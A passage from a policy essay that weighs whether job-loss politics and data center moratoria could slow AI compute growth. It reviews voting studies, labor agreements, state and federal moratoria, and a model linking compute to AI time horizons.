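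The paper's preferred estimate is that one additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by 1.3 percentage points. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had added 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than one at the 25th, which would have raised his share by about 0.9 points. By the paper's calculation, if exposure had hardly risen before the election, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency.

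That calculation is fragile. Pennsylvania changes sides by 0.01 percent of the vote, and in an election that close, many other small influences could also have been decisive. The preferred estimate uses the location of industries in 1980 to predict exposure. When European robot adoption was also substituted for American adoption, the full model gave an effect of 6.8 points, but with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. The data describe counties, so they cannot show that the people who lost work to robots were the ones who switched to Trump.

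Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, come closer to answering that question because they study individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They predicted each person's likely occupation from personal characteristics and the local job market before robots spread, then combined that prediction with how easily machines could do the occupation's work and how fast the country was installing robots.

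Bocconi University, where the three authors worked, reports that people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That difference is large relative to these parties' support in the sample, which was only about 5 percent. It remained after the authors accounted for attitudes to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. They regard automation as only one of several causes of the political shift, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Stanig suspects that anger turned right partly because unions had declined.

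Job loss may also make people withdraw from politics. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier paper by the same authors, found that people more exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics. *The “Losers of Automation”* finds the strongest support for the radical right among people whom automation threatens but who are still just about managing financially, so fear of job loss may change more votes than job loss itself.

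AI threatens a different group of workers, with more office workers and graduates. Using surveys from 26 European countries, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* still finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are also more likely to support the radical right. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that educated workers may not react very differently.

These studies show that automation can change how people vote, but they don't show that voters will restrict it. Trump campaigned mainly against trade deals and immigration, and in office he imposed tariffs, not limits on robots. Congress also passed no cap on the number of jobs that businesses could give to machines, though such limits were popular. In a 2017 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58 percent of Americans wanted a cap even if machines did the work better and more cheaply.

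### What people ask for when they hear about AI and jobs

Experiments can test whether talk of job loss makes people demand limits on AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician, while a control group read nothing.

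In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The other two statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. Around 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they could no longer detect any effect on policy views.

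Reading a short text from an invented politician is a much weaker influence than losing a job, and these answers predate most of the AI news of 2025 and 2026. Information about a worker's own job seems to have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

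Other evidence links AI and automation to support for redistribution. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment with 1,041 British adults, participants assigned to use generative AI felt no more at risk of losing their jobs and liked the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. European survey data in Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right?* show that workers more exposed to automation favor redistribution more and social investment less. Social investment includes training, so retraining may be a less popular response than politicians assume.

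In a survey of about 2,500 working-class American voters for the advocacy group Working Families Power, 73 percent worried that AI would cause job losses, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most Americans want to keep the dignity of a paid job even if they could have a secure income without one, and that most want AI's profits shared widely. Someone who wants both might support limits on replacing workers, or a tax on AI companies, without wanting fewer data centers.

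A survey experiment from June 2026, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, measures demand for AI regulation separately from demand for redistribution. The distinction matters because the two demands would affect compute very differently.

### Rules on using AI, paying workers and building AI

A rule on use limits what employers may do with AI, for example by forbidding a hospital to replace nurses with it. A compensation rule gives money, job training or public jobs to people who have lost work. A rule on building limits data centers, chips or the training of new models, and is the only one of the three that restricts compute directly.

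Compensation can still affect compute, depending on who pays for it. Giving a million displaced workers $30,000 each per year would cost a government $30 billion annually. If the money comes from general taxes, AI companies lose nothing. If it comes from a tax on AI sales, the tax would take about a tenth of the industry's revenue, which Jared Bernstein put at just under $300 billion. Compensation may also weaken the case for restrictions. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems let a society adopt productive technology without leaving some people much worse off, and that unrest becomes far more likely without such systems.

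The best-known American labor victories over automation and AI limit how employers use the technology. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. In early 2025 their union agreed to a new contract that runs until 2030. Like the previous contract, it forbids fully automated terminals and equipment that works without people. Employers may install partly automated equipment if they protect dockworkers' jobs. Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union against automation. The contract has no effect on data centers, and most port equipment uses very little AI compute.

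The dockworkers had unusual power because their strike stopped much of the country's trade at once, and because an employer cannot secretly install a driverless crane. An accounting firm's staff could not do comparable damage in a three-day strike, and software might do part of their work while they were on strike.

About 11,500 Hollywood writers won an agreement in 2023 after striking for 148 days. The agreement barred studios from treating AI as a writer or using AI-written material to reduce a human writer's pay or credit. Studios also could not force writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they supplied came from AI. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The studios did not promise to stop training AI models on scripts, and the writers' union only reserved its right to object. The agreement protected writers' income and credit, but it did not limit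 how much compute a studio or an AI developer could use.

California's 2026 law forbids employers from firing someone solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Employers may still use AI to rank staff and recommend dismissals, as long as a person makes the decision. If a manager approves 200 recommendations in an hour, each worker gets 18 seconds of human attention, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is enough. Employers may also replace staff with AI if a human decides to do it. The law may make dismissals fairer, but employers will probably buy about as much AI as before.

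### How broad limits on use would have to be

Limits on use could slow compute growth indirectly. If employers cannot use AI for certain work, they buy less of it, AI companies earn less, and investors have less reason to pay for data centers. The effect depends mainly on how much revenue the limits remove.

The Hollywood agreement could reduce AI sales only slightly. If studios would otherwise have replaced all 11,500 writers with AI at $10,000 a year each, the lost sales would be $115 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of the industry's revenue.

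A national law against replacing workers with AI would matter more. Suppose American customers provide half of the world's AI revenue, employers account for 60 percent of that, and half of employers' spending goes to AI that replaces workers. The law would then apply to 15 percent of world AI revenue. If it prevented two-thirds of those sales, world AI revenue would fall by 10 percent. The loss would be smaller if employers bought AI to assist the workers they had to keep, or moved the work to countries without such a law.

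The next table shows how far different losses would set back AI revenue, if growth then continued at its old rate.

| Revenue lost | Delay if revenue doubles each year | Delay if revenue grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 months | about 3 months |
| 25% | 5 months | about 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months | about 20 months |

If AI revenue were doubling annually, limits on use would have to cut it in half to delay it by a year. Even a complete American ban on replacing workers with AI would not do that under the assumptions above. Compute would probably be delayed by less than revenue, because hyperscalers can also buy chips with their advertising and software income.

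Investors, however, care more about future revenue than about this year's. American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and much of the $2 trillion to $3 trillion that Bernstein thinks the industry needs would presumably come from that money. A credible national ban on replacing office workers could therefore make lenders and shareholders withdraw well before sales fell. The effect would be greatest when companies depend heavily on outside money, as they do now.

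Limits on AI use would need to cover most office work in several large economies to slow compute growth much, and they would need to stop AI from replacing workers rather than just require a human signature. Investors would also have to expect the limits to last. None of the three American examples comes close to meeting these conditions.

### Would mass job loss unite voters against AI?

In *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that rapid job loss could cause a larger backlash than other complaints about AI. He says worries about privacy or misinformation have persisted for years without sustained protest. Job losses would affect supporters of both parties and people at every income level, from cashiers to programmers. If unemployment stayed high, the anger could last for years.

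Displaced workers alone would not form a majority. If AI eliminated eight million jobs, and everyone who lost one voted, they would equal about 5 percent of the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024. That is enough to decide a close election, but a majority would have to include many people who still had jobs and feared losing them. Such a majority is plausible because far more workers worry about AI than have lost work to it.

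The coalition would also have to agree on what to demand. A worker replaced by an existing AI model would gain little from a ban on new data centers, since the model would keep running. That worker has more reason to demand money or a rule that makes the employer hire people again. Someone who expects to lose a job to a future model has a better reason to slow AI development. Fear of job loss may therefore produce more support for limits on compute than actual job loss.

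American experience in the 1960s suggests that governments are more likely to respond to job loss with aid than with limits on technology. Early in that decade, many Americans feared that automation would keep unemployment high. The government set up a commission, whose recommendations included a guaranteed income, relocation aid and public jobs. Unemployment then fell and the fear faded. Weinberg warns that slow job losses could also be too scattered to create a movement.

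A political response can also come very late. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, partly because of competition from China, but Washington did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. If a backlash against AI takes 5 to 20 years to develop, as Geoffrey Miller guessed, it may come too late to delay dangerous AI.

A strong anti-AI coalition would be much more likely if well-organized occupations suffered a fast, visible wave of layoffs that employers openly attributed to AI. Without such a wave, the evidence on robots and trade suggests that displaced workers will get some financial help and that politicians will direct much of the workers' anger toward other targets. A national limit on compute would be the least likely result unless other groups also wanted it.

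### Political violence

Some researchers expect AI to increase the risk of political violence. The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI creates conditions that have often preceded such violence, as Wilkins reports in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*. He points to communities that had no say over data centers, corporate surveillance and government support for technology companies. He warns that the danger may shift to researchers and local officials as executives hire more guards.

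This argument describes a risk and does not forecast attacks, since such conditions are common and most angry people never attack anyone. But attacks have already occurred. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the danger of human extinction from AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some social media users celebrated the attack. The suspect had used the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

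Violence would be wrong, and it would also be an unreliable way to slow AI. A company that owns many data centers can spend more on security and keep building. In 1830 the government responded to machine breaking by sending the army, and a modern government might also treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. Violence could also drive away moderate voters, whose support any law would need. Transformer argues that organized politics makes attacks less likely because it gives angry people something useful to do.

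### Alliances between AI-safety advocates and workers

AI-safety advocates, who worry mainly about catastrophe, have few supporters. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 demanded that companies stop racing to build more powerful AI and drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, the public ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Workers worried about their jobs are far more numerous, so some advocates want to ally with them.

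Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will eventually legislate on AI, and that groups with organized supporters will shape the result. A pro-AI political fund, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks safety advocates can match the industry's power only with the help of people who care about jobs, surveillance or their children. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but also wants to recruit people through these more immediate concerns.

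Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears it would drop the issue of catastrophic risk as soon as legislators began to bargain. He also thinks the demands that draw crowds are often poor policy, and that a clumsy campaign could waste the advantages safety advocates already have in respected experts and broad, if vague, public support for regulation.

Leicht's objection is reasonable if the goal is better safety testing. A union has little reason to use its influence to demand tests for dangerous capabilities, and might accept severance pay and a promise of human review instead. The objection is weaker if the goal is only to slow the growth of compute, because a law that limits construction does that whether its supporters fear extinction or unemployment.

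Such an alliance would still have to agree on limits to building, which not all of labor wants. Construction unions gain work from data centers, while office workers may see them as a threat to their jobs. Local residents often object for their own reasons, such as electricity bills, water and noise. They can also pressure a county board without first winning over Congress. McCoy counts data centers among the issues that could bring hundreds of people to a protest.

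## Limits on data centers

State and local governments can slow AI scaling by restricting data centers, even though county boards have no say over which AI models a company trains and state legislatures cannot limit chip production in Taiwan. Data centers need land, electricity, water and permits. Local governments control land use, and utilities and grid operators decide when a site can connect to the grid. State agencies issue permits for stormwater runoff and for air pollution from gas turbines and backup generators. If any of them refuses, the chips must wait or go somewhere else.

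Developers measure a data center's size by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, would power five campuses like Van Nieuwerburgh's example.

### How governments restrict data centers

The simplest limit is a zoning ban. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centers from the permitted uses of one site in February 2026, less than two weeks after residents learned of a plan to build one there. The ban lasts until a later council reverses it.

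A moratorium usually stops new permits while officials write permanent rules. Ruddock's *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (2025) reports that towns or counties in at least 14 states had adopted one by December 2025. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* cites a November 2026 count of 372 moratoria and 43 permanent bans, so about nine in ten of these restrictions were temporary.

During a pause on new grid connections, a developer can still build a data center but cannot get electricity from the grid. The developer can wait or generate its own power, usually by burning gas.

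Other rules make data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need. In Virginia, those that sign electricity contracts from January 2027 must commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). For a 200-megawatt campus that costs $8.2 billion, the collateral would be at most $300 million, less than 4 percent of the total. The 14-year commitment may be harder to accept, because a developer whose tenant rents for four years at a time, as Meta will at Hyperion, may have to keep paying for electricity after the tenant leaves. Microsoft can make that commitment much more easily than a neocloud can.

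States with more than half of the country's planned capacity already have such rules. Rystad Energy, a research firm, expects the rules to have a more lasting effect than moratoria, mainly by deterring speculative projects. Many of those projects would have failed anyway, so losing them may not reduce compute by much.

### New York's executive order

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide data center moratorium in the country. It covers data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental agency must put on hold their applications for any permit it has discretion to refuse, unless it had already declared the application complete, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It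 does not affect local permits or state approvals that go to anyone who meets fixed requirements.

The pause ends when another state agency finishes a review of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the review will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. A developer could avoid the order by planning a 49-megawatt site, but not by planning two such sites next to each other, because the order counts adjoining sites as one.

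The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Hochul issued her own order instead. By late November she had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

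Neither measure would affect national compute much. New York's grid operator has received requests for nearly 12 GW of power for data centers, compared with 474 GW of requests in Texas.

### The pause in Texas

The 474 GW is more than five times the most electricity the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. Much of it will never be built, partly because developers request power for the same project in several places. The state's chief utility regulator has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Even so, Texas has more planned capacity than any other state.

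In August Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and paused new connections in the meantime. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. Campaigners then noticed that some permits were still going through, and the agency shut down its electronic filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

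The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost reelection to Democrat Gina Hinojosa. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Developers are hurrying to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office on January 19, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. ERCOT's own pause on new connections is still in force. ERCOT plans to report its findings on December 10, and the utility regulators are due to discuss them a week later.

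Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature passes protections for electricity customers and water supplies. She also wants to end the industry's tax breaks and give communities a say over projects. She can probably impose the moratorium herself, since Abbott's pause also came from the governor's office, but the other two promises need legislation, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). She has said she does not think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

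The length of her moratorium depends on the state Senate, where Republicans have 19 of the 31 seats. A deal looks possible because a Republican senator has filed a bill on data centers' cooling, water use, grid connections and tax breaks, and he and his 15 joint authors make up a majority of the chamber. The bill would take effect in September 2027. But the session ends on May 31, and the Texas legislature meets only every second year unless the governor calls it back. If the two sides don't agree by then, Hinojosa would have to extend the pause, call a special session or give up her main condition for ending it.

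### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale." It also covers any facility above 20 megawatts that has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI.

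The bill would do far more than the state pauses. Under it, construction may not "commence or proceed", so work on half-finished buildings would also stop. The bill also forbids "upgrading" existing data centers but doesn't define the word. If upgrading includes replacing old chips, the country's AI compute would shrink as the chips wore out. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI use to any country without comparable laws, which would make it harder to build the data centers abroad instead.

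The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met a long list of conditions. These include government approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses from AI, a local veto over new data centers, and union jobs at any that companies build.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. It expires when the current Congress ends in early January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most do not support a moratorium. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that only 61 of 393 winning congressional candidates backed a ban or moratorium at any level of government. President Trump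 would also probably veto the bill.

| Measure | What it stops | Status in early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | Discretionary state environmental permits, 50 megawatts and above | In force | Ends with the state's review, perhaps in mid-2027 |
| New York legislature's bill | State permits, 20 megawatts and above, for one year | Passed; no decision by Hochul as of late November | She must act by the end of the year |
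| Texas permit pause | State environmental permits | Ended in mid-November | Hinojosa takes office on January 19 |
| Texas grid pause | New large data center connections | In force | ERCOT report on December 10 |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide | Introduced, not passed | Expires in early January |

### The vote in November 2026

J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local measures on data centers on the November 3 ballot, and all but one, in North Dakota, went against development. At least 14 Ohio towns passed bans or restrictions, Sunnucks reports, and in Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters rejected rezoning land for a data center.

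The races for governor affect much more capacity. In Ohio, Amy Acton won on a promise of a moratorium until data centers paid all their energy costs, supplied their own electricity and met environmental rules. Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a one-year construction ban in Georgia, and David Crowley wants a pause in Wisconsin during an environmental review, according to Infobae's *Cuatro gobernadores electos de Estados Unidos quieren frenar los centros de datos* (2026). Republicans have also backed pauses. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, has proposed a temporary one, and Abbott imposed one before he lost.

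Texas, Georgia and Ohio hold more than 40 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, according to an estimate by the investment bank Evercore ISI reported in Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) lists 88.4 GW for Texas, 21.9 GW for Ohio and 20.2 GW for Georgia, together about a third of the national total. The 41 percent in its title covers all nine states whose governors have promised or imposed a pause.

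These shares overstate what the governors can stop. Thomas notes that the new governors promised pauses rather than bans, and that the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide is less exposed to them. Rystad Energy also expects developers to build only 121 GW of the 300 GW it counts as planned for 2027 to 2030.

Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution wrote after the election that the results "may lead to more policy shifts", Cameron reports. J.P. Morgan's Stephanie Aliaga said the AI buildout had been on the ballot and had lost, but noted that earlier attempts to slow it had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

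### Why people oppose data centers

Higher electricity bills are the most common worry about data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll before the election, 77 percent of Americans feared that data centers would raise electricity costs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Half feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. In a Gallup poll, opponents of data centers were most concerned about the use of natural resources such as water and power.

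Some people fear that AI will take their jobs, while others think a data center brings too few jobs to be worth hosting. Oracle's representatives say that its campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune has put the number needed to run it at about 100. Fear of being replaced might make a labor movement want to stop AI, whereas a promise of more local jobs could satisfy people who object that a data center brings too few.

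Distrust of AI is also widespread. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 79 percent of voters considered safety more important than innovation in AI. Answers to such a general question are weak evidence of why someone votes against a particular data center.

The polls don't give a precise ranking of these motives, since someone who worries about AI and jobs may oppose a data center because of its noise. Opposition also varies widely between polls. In March, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed local construction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But in June, a poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that 34 percent would oppose a data center near their home and 38 percent would support one. More than a quarter of respondents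 in the June poll took neither side, so the wording probably explains part of the gap.

In the poll that Axios reported, 49 percent supported a moratorium and 16 percent opposed one. Only 8 percent of the people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. This is some evidence against the blogger Matthew Yglesias's argument that data centers meet the same opposition as solar farms and apartment buildings. Neighbors may lead the opposition at zoning hearings, but many people who don't know of a data center near their home also want fewer of them.

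### How far this is a labor backlash

Most of this opposition is not a labor backlash, because job loss does not seem to be its main cause. Unemployment was low, and voters had more immediate complaints about electricity and water. Fear of job loss probably added to the opposition, since half of Americans worry about it, but the polls do not show that this fear decided the vote.

Organized labor has not led the campaign either. CBS News' *Data center inaction* reports that environmental groups in Illinois have criticized proposals from both unions and the data center industry in negotiations over a state bill. Acton wants Ohio data centers to use union labor, which would give construction unions a reason to support projects that meet her terms.

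Some supporters of a pause on new data centers want it for reasons unrelated to jobs. Jared Bernstein favors a pause of less than a year, perhaps six months, because it would give voters a say and slow a boom he considers a bubble. He admits in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* that it would mean fewer construction jobs.

Limits on compute can therefore arise without mass unemployment, so they are more likely than the weak evidence of a labor backlash alone would suggest. If companies paid for the grid and used less water, much of the opposition might fade while construction continued. Those changes would give people who feared for their jobs no reason to drop their opposition, so large AI layoffs could make the opposition broader and harder to satisfy.

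### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*.

Some of the $130 billion is for projects that were delayed and may still open, though Jefferson Public Radio describes all of it as construction that towns stopped. In its first report, covering May 2024 to March 2025, Data Center Watch classified $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion and delayed about $93 billion.

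At the price of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus, $37 billion would pay for about 0.9 GW. If opponents blocked that much every quarter, they would stop 3.6 GW a year. Rystad expects companies to add about 36 GW a year in 2027 and 2028, so the loss would be up to a tenth of the buildout. Rystad also expects only 40 percent of announced projects to go ahead. If the same share of the blocked projects would have gone ahead, the loss would be nearer 4 percent. But some developers announce the price of the buildings without the chips. If the $37 billion excludes chips, the blocked capacity would be about three times as large.

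Opposition had not stopped data center construction from growing before the election. Construction spending was still at a record in October, even though the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled in early 2026. This should reassure the industry only mildly, because builders in October were mostly working on sites approved long before.

On election night, the investor Brad Gerstner said on a podcast that about 25 to 35 percent of next year's American data center construction could be at risk. He invests in AI companies, and he was guessing before anyone knew what the new governors would do. Losing all of the at-risk construction would remove 9 to 13 GW of the 36 GW that Rystad expects in a typical year, but some of it could still be built.

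Rystad's own estimates are much lower. It expects a new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 GW of capacity. That would rise to about 7 GW if agencies then take six to eight months to issue approvals, and to more than 10 GW if the pauses last another year. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, and only 16 percent of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. Slow construction is already delaying nearly a third of the capacity due in those two years. Some projects may lose no time to a permit pause because their transformers would have arrived late anyway.

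### From lost sites to lost compute

Rystad's longest pause is a starting point for estimating the effect on compute. It would leave the United States with about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. If half of the 177 GW would have been for AI, and the entire 7 GW shortfall is AI capacity, then AI capacity would be about 8 percent lower than without the pause.

Developers would replace some of this capacity elsewhere. Brian Strawberry, an economist at the construction consultancy FMI, says a community that refuses a data center sends it "to the next county". States with neither a statewide pause nor new regulators, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana, hold about half of the capacity that Rystad expects but builders have not started. But a developer who moves has to join another queue for electricity and compete for the same electricians. Suppose developers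 replace 2 GW in other states by the end of 2029.

Some American developers could also build in Canada, which has abundant hydroelectric power, or in other countries. They can train models in foreign data centers, although they may worry about security and must find electricity there too. If they replace another 1 GW abroad, the shortfall drops to 4 GW, or about 4.5 percent of AI capacity.

About half of Texas's planned data center capacity is at sites that will generate some or all of their own electricity, but on-site power would not help them much under Abbott's pause. The pause covered the air permits that gas plants need and the stormwater permits that every project needs. On-site power is more useful where only grid connections are on hold.

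A federal law overriding state and local rules (preemption) could in principle remove the whole shortfall, but a Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass one. Even Trump, in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, told his advisers not to propose overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The president could offer developers federal land, where local zoning matters much less, but a private gas plant there would usually still need a state permit.

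If AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a shortfall of 4.5 percent after three years lowers the growth rate to about 2.46-fold. The table shows how much later companies would reach a given amount of compute. It includes the midpoint of Gerstner's guess, with 30 percent of the 2027 buildout lost and none of it replaced. It assumes that half of all data center capacity is for AI.

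| Case | AI capacity lost | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause, some projects move | 4.5% | under 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Long pause, no projects move | 8% | about 1 month | 2.5 months |
| 30% of the 2027 buildout lost | 19% | about 3 months | 6 months |

The true delay might be shorter, because companies short of electricity would switch off their oldest chips first and give the power to newer ones. It might be longer if the vote made lenders more cautious about data centers everywhere. Data center companies' shares fell just after the election, which suggests this could happen.

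The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has calculated that a one-year moratorium in one state would delay AI progress by hours, according to a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*. His estimate is short partly because it counts improvements in efficiency, which let developers get the same capability from less compute, as well as new data centers. New data centers increase capacity by roughly a quarter each year, while efficiency improves several-fold. If a state hosts 3 percent of new capacity and efficiency improves fourfold a year, the moratorium delays progress by a day or two even if no project moves to another state. For Texas, which has about 23 percent of planned capacity, the same calculation gives a week or two.

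A national halt would have a much larger effect. If the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill stopped all American data center construction for a year and growth then resumed at its old rate, compute in the United States would end up about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. It would fall further behind if the bill's ban on upgrades kept companies from replacing worn-out chips.

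## How much delay a compute slowdown produces

If developers end up a year behind in compute, AI capabilities could arrive less than a year late, because researchers might find better training methods in the meantime. But finding those methods takes chips for experiments, so a compute shortage could slow that research too.

### A model linking compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which training compute and training methods (algorithms) together determine an AI model's time horizon, and experiments determine how fast the algorithms improve. The model uses five quantities:

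- Y is the time horizon at 50 percent success, in minutes.
- C is the compute that goes into training, in arithmetic operations.
- E is the compute that goes into experiments.
- A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles, each operation of training does the work of two.
- t is time in years.

The first equation is Y = F(A × C), where Y is the horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, and F can be any smooth function. The horizon depends only on "effective compute", A × C, so doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute.

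The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, for example, researchers need four times the experimental compute to improve algorithms twice as fast.

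The result follows in three steps, with every growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If experimental compute stopped growing, each improvement would make the next one harder and progress in algorithms would fade. Steady progress therefore requires steadily more experiments, and the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of E:

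growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, then C and E both grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that the multiplier relating compute growth to horizon growth, γ × (1 + λ/β), is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of R&D compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so training with ten times the compute and the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

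These equations leave out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them as a second input and assume staff keeps growing 60 percent a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points that covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The share rose to 95 percent after they adjusted for the fact that Meta trained its larger Llama models on no more text than its smaller ones.

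The test uses only two families, and most of the horizons are estimated from scores on other benchmarks. It also covers only the first equation, so it cannot show whether experimental compute is what limits progress in algorithms, which matters more for the size of the delay.

The line also flattens somewhat at the top, which suggests that further compute may extend the horizon by less. In that case, each milestone would need more compute, and a slowdown would delay it longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for the flattening, the slowdown they project delays the milestone of one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

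### A projection based on old plans

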